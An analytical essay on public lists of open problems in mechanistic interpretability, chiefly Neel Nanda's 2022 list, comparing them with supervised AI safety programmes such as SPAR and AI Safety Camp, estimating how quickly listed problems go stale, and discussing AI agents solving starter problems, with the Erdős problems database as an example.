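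The paper shows how much work a one-line entry can involve. The team at the University of Alicante first had to build suitable examples. GPT-2 reads text in chunks called tokens, and common strings such as "ABC" form a single token, so their letters can't be studied one by one. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter acronyms, only 2,740 split into three tokens, and the team reduced this to 1,154 by leaving out those with Q, U or X. The team also needed nouns whose capital letter forms its own token, and found 381 in a list of 6,775. They combined these at random to make 800 examples such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)", which the model was very unlikely to have memorised.

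They then used activation patching, this time inserting activity from an altered prompt into a run on the original one. To separate different flows of information, they changed either the word whose initial the model had to predict, the words before it, or the letters the model had already written. Four attention heads contributed most to the prediction, by attending from the last letter written to the start of the next word and copying its initial. The earlier letters helped these heads find the right word. The full circuit has eight of the model's 144 heads. When the team replaced the output of each of the other 136 heads with its average, the model did the task slightly better than before.

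The list may not have led to this paper. García-Carrasco and colleagues write that they chose the task mainly because it involves predicting three tokens in a row, whereas earlier work had looked at single tokens. That is a good scientific reason, and researchers could have thought of it without Nanda's help. They used his TransformerLens library, which may have contributed more to this result than the list entry did.

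The same paper shows that the trackers miss finished work and that counting all of that work would overstate what the list achieved. A literature search for answers to the 339 rows would find many more than 29, but some would come from researchers who had never opened the list.

### Addition and number sequences

Multi-digit addition is a closer match. Problem 3.8, rated B, is to explain how a small network adds or subtracts five-digit numbers, and Nanda's introduction uses a one-layer network doing five-digit addition as an example problem. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer network that adds numbers of any chosen length. They found that the network works on the digits in parallel and uses different methods for different positions. They also explained why it does badly on a rare kind of sum. The spreadsheet links to Quirke's October 2023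 account of the work.

The match suggests an influence but doesn't prove one, because ordinary addition is an obvious next step for anyone who knows Nanda's earlier explanation of how a network does modular addition.

The project also shows how hard it is to say when a listed problem is finished. The first paper covered only addition, which is half of the entry. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) then studied two- and three-layer networks that do both. They added more of the cases where networks failed to the training data, mostly sums in which a carry passes through a long run of digits, and most of the resulting networks got over 99.999% of problems right. Across 46 networks, the accurate ones shared the same basic circuit, and closer tests confirmed how they pass carries along, which earlier analyses had left open. A tracker that records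 only whether work exists doesn't distinguish between the two papers.

Problem 2.2, also rated B, is to explain how a model continues sequences such as "1 2 3 4" or the days of the week. In the Coda table, one contributor describes using a July hackathon to find components that GPT-2 shares between sequences, including a head that outputs the next member. They call the work "rushed and crude" and hope to continue it. Bailey's spreadsheet also links to a post on how GPT-2 Small handles time and to a paper that continued it, but lists both only as related work. Someone else claimed the problem again in April 2024. The row counts as one problem with existing work, although it includes an unfinished weekend project, a paper on a neighbouring question and a newcomer who thought there was still work to do.

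Of the results on these four problems, only Smith's clearly began with the list. The others show that Nanda chose questions researchers considered worth answering, at least in 2023 and 2024. That is a reason for newcomers to look for a sensible problem there, but it is weak evidence of how many of them reach an answer.

### Skill as a measure of success

In the introduction to *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda writes that if a project flops but the newcomer gains skills and experience, "that's still a big win". He expects people to get confused and stuck, and recommends being happy with having learned a lot. He also says that partial progress should be much easier, even on B problems. If learning counts as success, the 68 harder entries without a note could include many successes, because someone who learned to use TransformerLens and then gave up would have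 had no reason to write a note.

One commenter in an online discussion of interpretability research had the impression that people very often took their projects from Nanda's list, and often did them to build skills. The commenter compared this with older sciences, where students spend years on toy problems that no serious researcher would work on. Apollo Research also called such lists "very useful for people breaking into the field". Both are impressions from people close to the field, and neither includes a count. If the commenter is right, many more people started projects than the handful named in the trackers, and most of them left no record.

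Learning is a reasonable goal for a first project, but it is a weak test of a problem list, because almost anyone who spends two weeks on a technical problem will learn something. A better test would compare what people learn from the list with what they would have learned by spending those two weeks on a course, on repeating a published experiment, or on a problem of their own. Nobody has made that comparison for Nanda's list.

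An easier test would be to look at what people did next. Someone who finishes an A problem and then solves a B problem faster than expected has probably gained skill, while someone who stops after a first project may have learned that the work doesn't suit them, which is also useful to know. The trackers could have collected some of this information by adding columns for hours spent and reasons for stopping.

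## Project banks that come with a supervisor

People who join a programme with a project bank get a deadline, which a public list can't impose, and a supervisor who proposed the project and wants to know the answer.

### From proposal to catalogue

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) runs online twice a year. Its spring 2026 catalogue had 137 projects, up from 46 a year earlier.

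Supervisors start the process by proposing research that a team can do in three months, with each participant working 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda* also requires them to explain how the research would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. They should have about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, and junior supervisors must stay close to what they already study. Supervisor applications for the spring round closed on 5 December, and SPAR announced its decisions ten days later.

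AI Safety Camp, another online programme, spends longer on each proposal. For its 11th edition, from January to April 2026, it guaranteed a call with an organiser to everyone who applied by 28 September to lead a project. The organisers also commented on the drafts, and applicants had until 19 October to revise them. The organisers judged only the revised version, considering how the work would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, whether it might do harm (most often by speeding up AI capabilities), and whether the lead had the skills and time. Leads could use someone else's idea if they understood it and cited it, so a problem from a public list would qualify.

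AI Safety Camp's proposal template covers much of what Nanda's entries don't specify. A lead writes a summary of 50 to 200 words, then a longer description. The suggested contents include the project's steps, what could go wrong, a backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions. Leads also state what the team will produce, which skills it needs, and its size, normally three to five people including the lead. The camp publishes the final plan, so newcomers can read a scoped project before applying.

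### What applicants see and how they get in

Each entry in SPAR's catalogue gives a title, the supervisor's name and affiliation, a short summary and some topic tags, but no difficulty rating. A few summaries refer to a longer proposal, and one advertises forty candidate research ideas, so that entry is itself a problem list. In another, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offers to supervise any project applicants propose if it is highly relevant to the work of Scher's team. The 137 entries don't correspond to 137 teams, because supervisors can propose several projects and need not run them all. Charles Martinet, who works on AI governance, has six entries.

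Supervisors decide what to ask applicants and whom to take, and they can reject everyone. SPAR warned spring 2026 applicants that supervisors would review applications as they arrived and that popular projects would fill up fast. SPAR doesn't require research experience, but competition has increased. Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs it, reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one in twelve.

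At AI Safety Camp, project leads choose their own teams. The 11th edition listed at least 27 projects, from short videos about AI risk to automated interpretability. The previous catalogue included two projects marked as needing a lead to go ahead. None of the problems on Nanda's list has a lead, and readers can start on them without one.

### A catalogue entry beside a list entry

The summary of one SPAR project, "Mech Interp on 1-Layer Networks", is a single sentence, almost as short as problem 3.5 on Nanda's list, which is about the minimum or maximum of two integers. Problem 3.5 includes a task for the network to perform, but the SPAR summary gives only the approach, low-level mechanistic interpretability, and the type of network. Anyone who found that summary on a public list would have to invent the question, as with Nanda's D-rated entry on lottery tickets.

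In SPAR, the supervisor, Rick Goldstein, can choose the task after the team has met. He might give a strong mathematician a task simple enough to analyse on paper, and a good programmer one that requires training hundreds of networks. Waiting to decide makes sense for a supervisor who doesn't yet know who will apply. It is riskier for applicants because, unless they ask first, they may commit three months to a project before they know what it is about.

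Other supervisors leave different decisions for later. Georg Lange's previous SPAR team built AI agents that explain single features of a language model, and the spring 2026 project extends this to whole circuits. The agents read attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other to produce a particular output and can have thousands of nodes. The project summary doesn't specify which model to use or how to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds plausible. Lange has supervised one round of this work and presumably knows where such agents go wrong, which a newcomer with only the summary would have to find out.

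AI Safety Camp had a similar project that season, with a much more detailed public summary. Konstantinos Krampis proposed collecting attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability data, and reducing each to its core. The team would then search for patterns that recur across prompts and test them by intervening on the model. This would produce a library of circuits, with evidence that each affects the model's behaviour.

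Suppose the first plan fails because the recurring patterns come from how the graphs were simplified and have little to do with the model. Someone working alone from a list might not notice, and if they did, they would have to decide alone what to do next. A team at the camp meets every week, and its lead has already had to think about a smaller version of the project. The lead could drop the automated search and have the team check one known circuit by hand, or decide that the failure is worth writing up. SPAR has required a midterm report as well as a final one, which gives its supervisors a similar chance to change the plan.

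Some leads expect the plan to change. Jonathan Kallay's project for the camp aimed to give consumers more influence over AI companies, initially by testing a new kind of company scorecard, but according to the summary, the participants would negotiate the actual plan. Chris Leong, who led a project on wise AI advisers in the previous edition, let team members pursue anything within the topic and warned that this required more independence. A newcomer on such a project still has somebody to ask, but has to do nearly as much scoping as they would for a loosely defined problem from a list.

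How much help a supervisor gives also depends on their experience. The camp accepts leads who are a year into a PhD or have completed an AI safety research programme, including the camp itself, so some have only slightly more experience than their teams. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support SPAR's newer and less experienced supervisors.

### A course without project owners

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* is a course with a deadline, but participants bring their own projects. They spend 25 hours on the project and publish the result. Once a week they join about eight peers and an AI safety expert for an hour to discuss progress, which gives each participant about seven minutes if the time is shared equally. The expert helps them scope and refine their ideas.

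The suggested reading in BlueDot's *Pick your project* includes "30-hour Open Weight Safety Projects", a collection of projects on models whose weights anyone can download. It also includes several research agendas, which are much harder to turn into a short project. Even a 30-hour project is too long for the sprint. BlueDot recommends spending at least a full day writing up a short project, which would leave about 17 hours for the research. Participants have to cut the project down before they start, and the check-ins are a good place to do it.

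| | SPAR | AI Safety Camp | BlueDot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the project | Supervisor | Project lead, with organisers' comments | Participant, with an expert's advice |
| Participant's time | 5–20 hours a week for 13 weeks | About 5 hours a week for 14 weeks | 25 hours in total |
| Supervisor's time | 2–10 hours a week | At least 10 hours a week, including the lead's own work | One hour a week for the whole group |
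| Final product | Report, with a Demo Day for presenting the work | Whatever the proposal specifies, and a presentation | Blog post and a thread on X |

(AI Safety Camp's figure for participants is from its 2024 edition, when it asked them to set aside five hours a week.) A SPAR participant works between 65 and 260 hours, so even the lightest commitment is more than twice as long as BlueDot's sprint. This difference alone would make a direct comparison of their results misleading.

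### Papers, jobs and ratings

According to SPAR's *Connecting rising talent with expertise to tackle risks from AI*, most projects lead to published papers or preprints. The programme gives no count, but Kairos has elsewhere reported more than 50 publications and more than 800 people supported. The autumn 2025 round had 309 participants on 80 projects, or nearly four per project. At that rate, 800 people would make up about 200 projects, and 50 publications would cover a quarter of them. If the 800 included the 309 autumn participants, who were still working on their projects at the time, excluding them would raise the share to about 40%. These figures don't support "most", though the true share could be higher, since papers take months to appear and both counts are lower bounds.

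SPAR's completion rate is also hard to establish, because its catalogue and its Demo Day must count projects differently. SPAR (2025) offered 46 projects in the spring and advertised more than 45 for the Demo Day that ended the round, but in the autumn it offered 80 and advertised more than 90. Some teams may have split up and presented separately, so the close match in the spring doesn't show that nearly every project was completed.

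Kairos also had an AI agent search for former participants in all its programmes, checked the results by hand, and found about 80 in full-time roles at organisations it considers core to AI safety. In *Head of SPAR*, a 2026 job advertisement, Kairos says it has trained more than 1,000 people, so the share is at most about 8%. Many participants finished only recently, and the count includes university organisers and workshop participants as well as people from SPAR. Kairos calls the count of 80 conservative, but published it while announcing $50 million in new funding, and no outsider has checked it.

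AI Safety Camp has better data. It commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, which Holton and Yagudin published in January 2024. They looked up the later careers of 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps and surveyed participants from all camps. They disclose that two of the firm's directors were former participants and that the organisers could comment before publication.

| Outcome | Number | Share | Source of data |
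|---|---|---|---|
| First AI or AI safety publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% | Career search |
| Plausible change of career towards AI safety | 8 of 101 | 8% | Career search and judgement |
| Camp was pivotal in starting alignment research | 4 of 24 | 17% | Survey |
| Camp was a nudge in a direction already chosen | 8 of 24 | 33% | Survey |
| Listed camp work on later applications | 14 of 20 | 70% | Survey |
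| Camp "greatly helped" their career | 7 of 23 | 30% | Survey |

The career search is more reliable than the survey because it doesn't depend on who chose to reply. Only about a tenth of all participants answered the survey. If the camp was pivotal for none of the others, the 17% falls to 4 of 249, or 1.6%. The 21 publications exclude the camp project and any work that continued it, so they measure whether people kept doing research.

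Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp. Even if they judged all eight careers correctly, a sample of 101 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4–15%. Their cost estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher depends on the same few people. They didn't assess the quality of anyone's research.

### Selection, scoping, supervision and deadlines

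Someone who completes a SPAR project has had a scoped question, a supervisor and a deadline, and was picked by a researcher from a large pool of applicants. Any of these four factors could explain why they finished. No data from these programmes separate their effects, though some of the evidence shows that selection matters.

Of the 21 people who published for the first time at AI Safety Camp, Holton and Yagudin excluded 13 from a stricter count because those 13 had earlier research experience in AI or related fields. They may well have published without the camp. The remaining eight had also applied to a safety programme, so they were already interested. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) adds that the mentor, the project and later opportunities all affect whether someone the fellowship selects goes on to publish.

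In a 2025 survey of 123 former fellows, analysed by MATS (2026), 32 said that better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The accompanying summary ranks connections and the CV above skills, which contradicts the counts. A public list can't supply a reference, and someone working from one would have to make their own connections. The listed benefits don't include a well-scoped question or a deadline, so the survey doesn't show how much either of these helped. It also over-represents successful alumni.

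There is even less evidence on deadlines. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a training programme that took a A$150 deposit from each participant and returned A$165 to those who attended at least 10 of 14 sessions and finished a project. All 19 people who completed the programme answered the final survey and rated the programme highly. The ratings exclude everyone who quit, and TARA had no comparison group without a deposit.

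SPAR now has enough applicants to run a randomized experiment. It could take applicants whom supervisors would have accepted if they had room and randomly assign them to four groups. The first would get only the catalogue summary, the second a full plan like the camp's, the third the plan and a deadline for a report, and the fourth all of this plus a supervisor. Random assignment would rule out selection as the explanation for differences between the groups. Comparing each group with the one before it would then measure the effect of adding scoping, a deadline or supervision.

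If 20% of one group finished and 30% of the next, SPAR would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Four groups would require nearly 1,200 people, about 290 of whom would need supervisors. The three groups without supervisors would be much cheaper to run and would be enough to test how much a better-written list helps people working alone.

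## How and how fast lists go stale

Supervisors propose new projects for every round of a programme such as SPAR, so an old idea drops out of the catalogue unless somebody still wants to supervise it. A public list has no such filter, so expired entries stay next to the good ones and newcomers have to tell them apart.

A listed problem can go stale in four ways. Someone may solve it, a better method may replace the suggested approach, a model or tool it requires may disappear or never become available, or researchers may stop caring about the answer.

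### Four ways for an entry to expire

Entry 6.39 in *200 COP in MI*, Nanda's post on techniques and tools, is a clear case of a solved problem. The task is to test whether GPT-3 can work out what a neuron responds to from the texts that activate it most. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI showed that GPT-4 could do this for some of the neurons in GPT-2. By September 2025, Nanda was writing in a guide for newcomers that simple AI agents could solve auditing games, in which they look for a goal researchers have hidden in another model. The matching page of the Coda table, *Tooling and Automation*, still listed the GPT-3 question unchanged in December 2025.

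Entry 6.3 expired because a better method arrived. It concerns direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component of a model adds to the score for the next word. The technique seems to work badly in GPT-Neo Small unless the researcher allows for the final layer, so Nanda suggested approximating that layer with a linear function. He also pointed to the tuned lens, then a project under way at the research group EleutherAI. The older logit lens takes a layer's activity h and applies the model's output matrix U to it directly. Leaving out normalisation, the tuned lens computes

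U(Aₗh + bₗ)

where researchers train the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ separately for each layer l. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the tuned lens a section of its own. A newcomer could still learn something by building a correction by hand, but would have to show that it beats a standard tool.

SAEs made many entries dated at once. In entry 1.6, for example, the task is to look through Neuroscope for interesting neurons in toy models. Many researchers now start instead with SAE features, which are usually easier to interpret. The exercise remains useful practice, because Nanda's guide still lists studying the texts with the highest activations among the essential techniques.

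Some entries depend on things that didn't exist when the list was written. Three entries in Nanda's post on reinforcement learning (8.10 to 8.12 in the post, 8.11 to 8.13 in the Coda table) are about a language model that CarperAI, a group that makes open-source training software, was expected to release. CarperAI was using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers steer the training. Nanda suggested investigating how the model differed from an ordinary one, whether it had circuits for long-term planning, and how its reward model, the part that scores answers, worked. *RL Interpretability*, the Coda page for this category, still called the model "forthcoming" in May 2026, so readers couldn't tell from the page whether it had been released.

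Researchers avoided the problem by using other models. *Exploratory Analysis of RLHF Transformers* (2023) used CarperAI's software to train GPT-2 to write negative film reviews, then loaded the versions from before and after training into TransformerLens. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied SAEs to a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find the features that raise or lower its scores. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues studied the patterns that RLHF leaves in a model's activity. A newcomer willing to replace CarperAI's model with another could have started in 2023. The subject has also become more important. Nanda points out in his guide that all leading models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and that interpretability researchers have neglected this.

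Staleness is hardest to notice when a problem has stopped being interesting. When Nanda wrote the post on techniques and tools, researchers had about three well-understood circuits in real language models, and he thought they might need at least 20 varied examples before concentrating on automation, so almost any new circuit was useful. By September 2025 he thought there were more than enough papers that found circuits, and that new work should use a circuit to reveal something deeper about the model. He had also stopped recommending work on small models trained on arithmetic and similar tasks, including the kind of work that had made him known. Researchers had learned that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubted that more detailed findings would carry over to real models.

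*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* gives a gloomier version of the same argument. Its author thinks modular addition is interesting only if the methods used to study it help explain higher-level reasoning, and that the GPT-2 circuit for completing names is still the most interesting one in any language model.

Other researchers have continued this work. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) studies another toy arithmetic problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks which seemed to add in different ways share one underlying algorithm, a much broader result than an explanation of another small network. Old problems can also be useful for testing new ideas. In a comment on Apollo's list, one reader suggested testing a theory about SAEs on small networks that find the largest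 number in a list, a problem close to Nanda's entry 3.5.

### From December 2022 to December 2025

Nanda began the list on 28 December 2022 and added the note withdrawing his recommendation on 19 July 2024. The note calls the list two years old, but it was less than 19 months old. By then, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters using SAEs, which the list doesn't mention.

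Apollo Research published a replacement for the old list that same month. A commenter, evidently Nanda, agreed that the old list was "SO out of date". About 30 of Apollo's 46 ideas depend on SAEs or on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a layer computes.

One of the 30 ideas was out of date the day it appeared. It was to measure how much it helps to start an SAE's encoder (the part that computes the features) as a mirror image of its decoder (the part that rebuilds the activity). Another commenter replied that this helps enormously, because it leaves far fewer features that never activate, and pointed to a paper's appendix that had already shown this.

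Less than 14 months later, in the September 2025 guide, Nanda placed incremental SAE research at the tail end of a fad, meaning a line of research that is very popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into its limits and then loses people's attention. He objected to small improvements in SAE design, first demonstrations that SAEs can do something, and projects that try them on a task just to see what happens. He had co-written some of the papers he was criticising. He made exceptions for tracing circuits through attribution graphs, for substantially different methods or repairs to conceptual flaws, and for projects that use SAEs as a tool to answer other questions.

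Sorting Apollo's 30 ideas by these descriptions takes some judgement, but gives roughly this result:

| Nanda's view in 2025 | Ideas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised: small refinements | 7 | New sparsity penalties, better starting values |
| Criticised: trying SAEs on something new | 4 | The speech model Whisper, the Mamba architecture |
| Excepted: tracing circuits | 6 | Tools for transcoders, features spread across layers |
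| Excepted: conceptual problems | 7 | Why features split in larger SAEs |
| Unclear | 6 | Public benchmarks, the effect of normalisation |

Of the 30 ideas, 11 fall under the criticism and 13 under the exceptions. The criticised ideas include some of the easiest for a beginner, since applying an existing tool to a new model needs little theory. The exempted ideas about conceptual problems often require a researcher to decide first what a feature is.

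The field's priorities changed again within three months. In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. The team would now judge its work by whether it helped with measurable stand-ins for safety problems in current models. This counts against another of Apollo's ideas, Lucius Bushnaq's proposal to understand a tiny language model completely. But Barez and colleagues still included complete understanding among six research orientations in November 2026, so a newcomer excited by Bushnaq's idea would not be alone in taking it seriously.

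### Twenty entries compared with recent literature

A small sample shows how the four kinds of expiry compare. It includes 12 of Nanda's entries, from six of his nine categories, and eight of Apollo's ideas. The sample isn't random, since it includes only entries for which other work provides some evidence. Each entry gets one main verdict, even if it expired in more than one way.

| Entry | Evidence | Verdict |
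|---|---|---|
| 1.6: interesting neurons in toy models | SAE features are usually easier to interpret | Better method |
| 2.4: acronyms | García-Carrasco and colleagues explained them in GPT-2 Small | Solved |
| 2.22: names in GPT-Neo | Nanda no longer considers a circuit enough | Lost interest |
| 3.8: five-digit addition and subtraction | Quirke and Barez explained both | Solved |
| 3.23: modular addition with a different activation function | Nanda advises against toy arithmetic | Lost interest |
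| 3.28: lottery tickets | Barez and colleagues still treat how networks learn as a live subject | Open |
| 4.1: dropout and privileged bases | Lewis Smith answered it for the toy model | Solved |
| 6.3: repairing direct logit attribution | The tuned lens | Better method |
| 6.39: GPT-3 explaining neurons | OpenAI did it with GPT-4 | Solved |
| 6.54: software for comparing two models | Barez and colleagues survey existing methods | Better method |
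| 8.10: CarperAI's model | Still "forthcoming" in the Coda table | Missing model |
| 8.13: a toy RLHF model | *Exploratory Analysis of RLHF Transformers* demonstrates tools without going deep | Open |
| Apollo: starting values for encoders | A paper had already tested the main suggestion | Solved |
| Apollo: tools for tracing circuits with transcoders | Neuronpedia now provides attribution graphs | Solved |
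| Apollo: shuffling training data for SAEs | A small refinement | Lost interest |
| Apollo: better sparsity penalties | A small refinement | Lost interest |
| Apollo: SAEs on Whisper | Applies a known tool to a new model | Lost interest |
| Apollo: a toy model of feature splitting | Barez and colleagues list splitting among the failures of SAEs | Open |
| Apollo: features common to many models | Barez and colleagues report that features vary between training runs | Open |
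| Apollo: understanding a tiny language model completely | Researchers disagree about the goal | Open |

Fifteen of the 20 have expired:

| Verdict | Nanda | Apollo | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 4 | 2 | 6 | 30% |
| Better method | 3 | 0 | 3 | 15% |
| Missing model or tool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| Lost interest | 2 | 3 | 5 | 25% |
| Still open | 2 | 3 | 5 | 25% |

Loss of interest affects more than the 25% of entries attributed to it. Nanda's criticisms also apply to the acronym circuit, five-digit addition and the starting values for encoders, which the table counts as solved. Including these three, there are eight entries that he would probably no longer recommend to someone who wants to contribute something new.

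A half-life gives a rough idea of speed. If entries expire at a constant rate, and n out of N are still open after t months, half of them expire every

h = t × ln 2 / ln(N/n)

months. By November 2026, two of Nanda's 12 entries were open after 47 months, so h is about 18 months. Three of Apollo's eight were open after 28 months, which gives 20 months. The agreement is partly luck. With four of Nanda's entries still open, his half-life would be 30 months, and a sample that favours entries with follow-up work will tend to make lists look shorter-lived than they are.

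Lists don't go stale at a constant rate either. People solve problems one at a time, but a change of fashion can remove a whole category within months. Nanda's two older fads, toy algorithmic models and the search for circuits, cover 71 of the 339 rows in the Coda table. Of the first 98 entries in Bailey's spreadsheet, 18 have finished work, and 16 of those belong to the same two categories, which Nanda later stopped recommending.

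### Why newcomers are the last to notice

Researchers publish papers when they take up a new subject, but rarely when they drop one. They stop starting projects on it and tell their colleagues why. Projects already under way still produce papers for months, and the paper that started the fad keeps collecting citations. Newcomers who learn the field from its best-known papers will therefore see a subject at its most popular after insiders have left it. Nanda describes this trap in his guide, and he often sees new people working on things he considers unproductive.

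Nanda's July 2024 warning is easy to miss, which makes this worse. It is at the top of the introduction, but a copy of the post on reinforcement learning saved in June 2025 or later doesn't include it. A newcomer who followed a link straight to that post would have had no reason to doubt it. The instructions at the top of Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* don't mention the warning either, and at least four people signed up for problems in the spreadsheet after July 2024.

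Newcomers who worked from a stale list may not have lost much. One beginner asked Nanda how to tell, before running any experiments, whether a question covers new ground or would only confirm something obvious. Nanda replied that this was a matter of research taste and recommended "just not caring" at first and concentrating on learning how to do anything at all. For the same reason, his guide warns about fads only after the stage of throwaway projects, which last one to five days each. Nanda wants newcomers to look for more exciting subjects once they move on to longer projects, but even then he presents his opinions as nudges and says that anyone who strongly believes in an unfashionable direction should try it.

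This is good advice for practice, but some kinds of expiry do more harm than others. A solved problem can be better than an open one because beginners can check their work. For example, someone who explains how a model does five-digit addition can compare their explanation with Quirke and Barez's. Beginners also learn the same debugging from a problem that has gone out of fashion. An outdated method is worse, since they may soon have to replace the tool they learned. If the model a problem calls for doesn't exist, they can't begin until they find a substitute, which may take more knowledge than they have.

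The advice stops working when the project has to impress somebody. Nanda calls good public work a newcomer's best credential, and a person without a supervisor has few others. A careful explanation of another small arithmetic network shows that a newcomer can do research, but it also suggests to a potential mentor that the newcomer hasn't kept up with the field. They could have found the earlier work with a few minutes of searching. In the guide, Nanda says that language models have made literature searches so easy that there is much less excuse for repeating old work.

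### Notes, new versions and live databases

A dated note is the easiest remedy, and Nanda's has lasted because it needs no upkeep. But the warning applies to the whole list, so readers can't tell from it which entries are still good. In the sample above, two of the 12 entries are still good, and a cautious reader would miss both.

Nanda uses dates more precisely in the 2025 guide. He marks recommendations of particular models "as of early Sept 2025" and opens the section on learning with AI tools with a warning that it will age fast. Readers can therefore doubt the choice of model and still use the advice on designing experiments. Nanda also added a link to his team's new approach that December, so he maintained the guide for at least three months.

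New versions work better but take the author much more work. In the July 2024 note, Nanda hoped to find time for a second version of the list. Apollo's list partly filled the gap. The 2025 guide contains a much shorter replacement, which lists seven starter projects and, for most of them, the skills they practise. One project is to repeat a study of how models refuse requests and extend it to a newer model. Seven projects are far easier to keep current than 339, and an author can update a project that extends a recent paper by switching to a newer paper.

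Readers can help maintain documents that are open to comment. Marius Hobbhahn's evaluations list accepts comments and contributions, although it is unclear how many outdated entries this has removed. Bailey's spreadsheet has a longer history, and people were still adding their names more than two years after it opened, but it omits finished work such as the acronym paper. People have a reason to sign up if they want a collaborator, but they gain little by updating someone else's table once they have finished a paper.

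The original text also stays the same after someone comments, unless the author edits it. The answer about starting values appears in a comment below Apollo's list, but the question is still in the entry. A reader who copies the ideas into their own document won't see the answer there.

People who compile lists of lists can filter by age. One compiler on LessWrong normally leaves out anything from before 2024, with possible exceptions for earlier versions and projects still being updated, but still includes Nanda's 2022 list, along with its warning. A cut-off is easy to apply, but it treats every entry in a list alike. Applied strictly to the sample, it would remove Nanda's two open problems and keep Apollo's five expired ones. A fixed date also becomes more lenient every year. With a half-life of 18 months, a list from January 2024 would have only about a quarter of its entries left by December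 2026. A compiler could instead use a moving limit, such as two years, and ask each list's author to confirm any older entries.

The most ambitious remedy is Lloyd's 2026 proposal, on the Effective Altruism Forum, for a live, visual database of AI safety research questions that shows the latest progress on each. AI would collect and categorise the material and do most of the updating. Lloyd found several partial versions, but none combines questions with live progress. For example, AISafety.com's map of the field has a graveyard for discontinued projects, and aisafetyfeed uses AI to summarise new work and rate its novelty. Lloyd also proposes recording how many people work on each approach to AI safety and for how long, which would help newcomers avoid crowded subjects. The database might help people working against the AI safety community, but Lloyd thinks restricting access could be counterproductive.

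Lloyd doesn't plan to pursue most of the ideas in the post, though one reader was keen to work on this one. Checking whether a model is available and searching new papers for solutions look like the easiest parts to automate. In the sample, those two checks could have caught seven of the 15 expired entries. Their results would still need some human review, because a paper on a similar problem may leave the listed one open. An incorrect "solved" label could do lasting damage, since it would discourage the people who might have discovered the mistake.

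The other eight expired because a better method appeared or researchers lost interest. People can disagree about both, so the database could record who no longer recommends a problem, when they said so and why. A newcomer looking at problem 2.22 would then see that Nanda had lost interest in plain circuit-finding by September 2025, and could decide whether that mattered for a two-week practice project.

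## When AI systems can do the starter problems

An open problem can lose much of its value to a newcomer if an AI agent could solve it for a few hundred dollars. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, running code and checking results. Agents do best on problems that are small, well specified and checkable. Good starter problems have the same traits, because a beginner has no supervisor to narrow the question or judge the answer.

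How solutions are checked matters most. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a solution costs c/p on average. If a program can reject the failures, a person has to read only the successful attempt. Otherwise, someone has to read about 1/p attempts, which at a 5% success rate means reading about 20 plausible reports to find one that is correct.

For Nanda's problem 3.5, on the minimum or maximum of two integers, an agent could train the network, propose weights and compare the outputs of the two on all 4,096 pairs. This check is only partial, because different mechanisms can give the same outputs. Problem 2.22, on names in GPT-Neo, has a score for each component but no rule for when an explanation is complete. Problem 3.28, on lottery tickets, has nothing to check until someone chooses a question. Agents will probably work through the list roughly in order of Nanda's difficulty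 ratings, from A to D.

Mathematics has the best record of what happens once AI systems can do the starter problems, because software can check a whole proof. Mathematicians write the statement and proof in a language called Lean, and the Lean program accepts the proof only if every step follows. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

### The Erdős problems database

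Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, scattered thousands of problems through his papers and letters. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, began collecting them on a website for his own use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how he chose the most sensible version of each ambiguous problem and, in August 2025, opened the site to comments. Bloom didn't write the list for newcomers, and some of its problems are very hard, but outsiders could soon get expert feedback on their work, which a public list usually can't offer. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted progress on Problem 1102 that November. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, replied the same day with an objection, then accepted the argument.

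The label "open" was unreliable because it meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, and Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted an AI proof of Problem 333, produced with a friend, Liam Price. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977.

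By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more in the literature.

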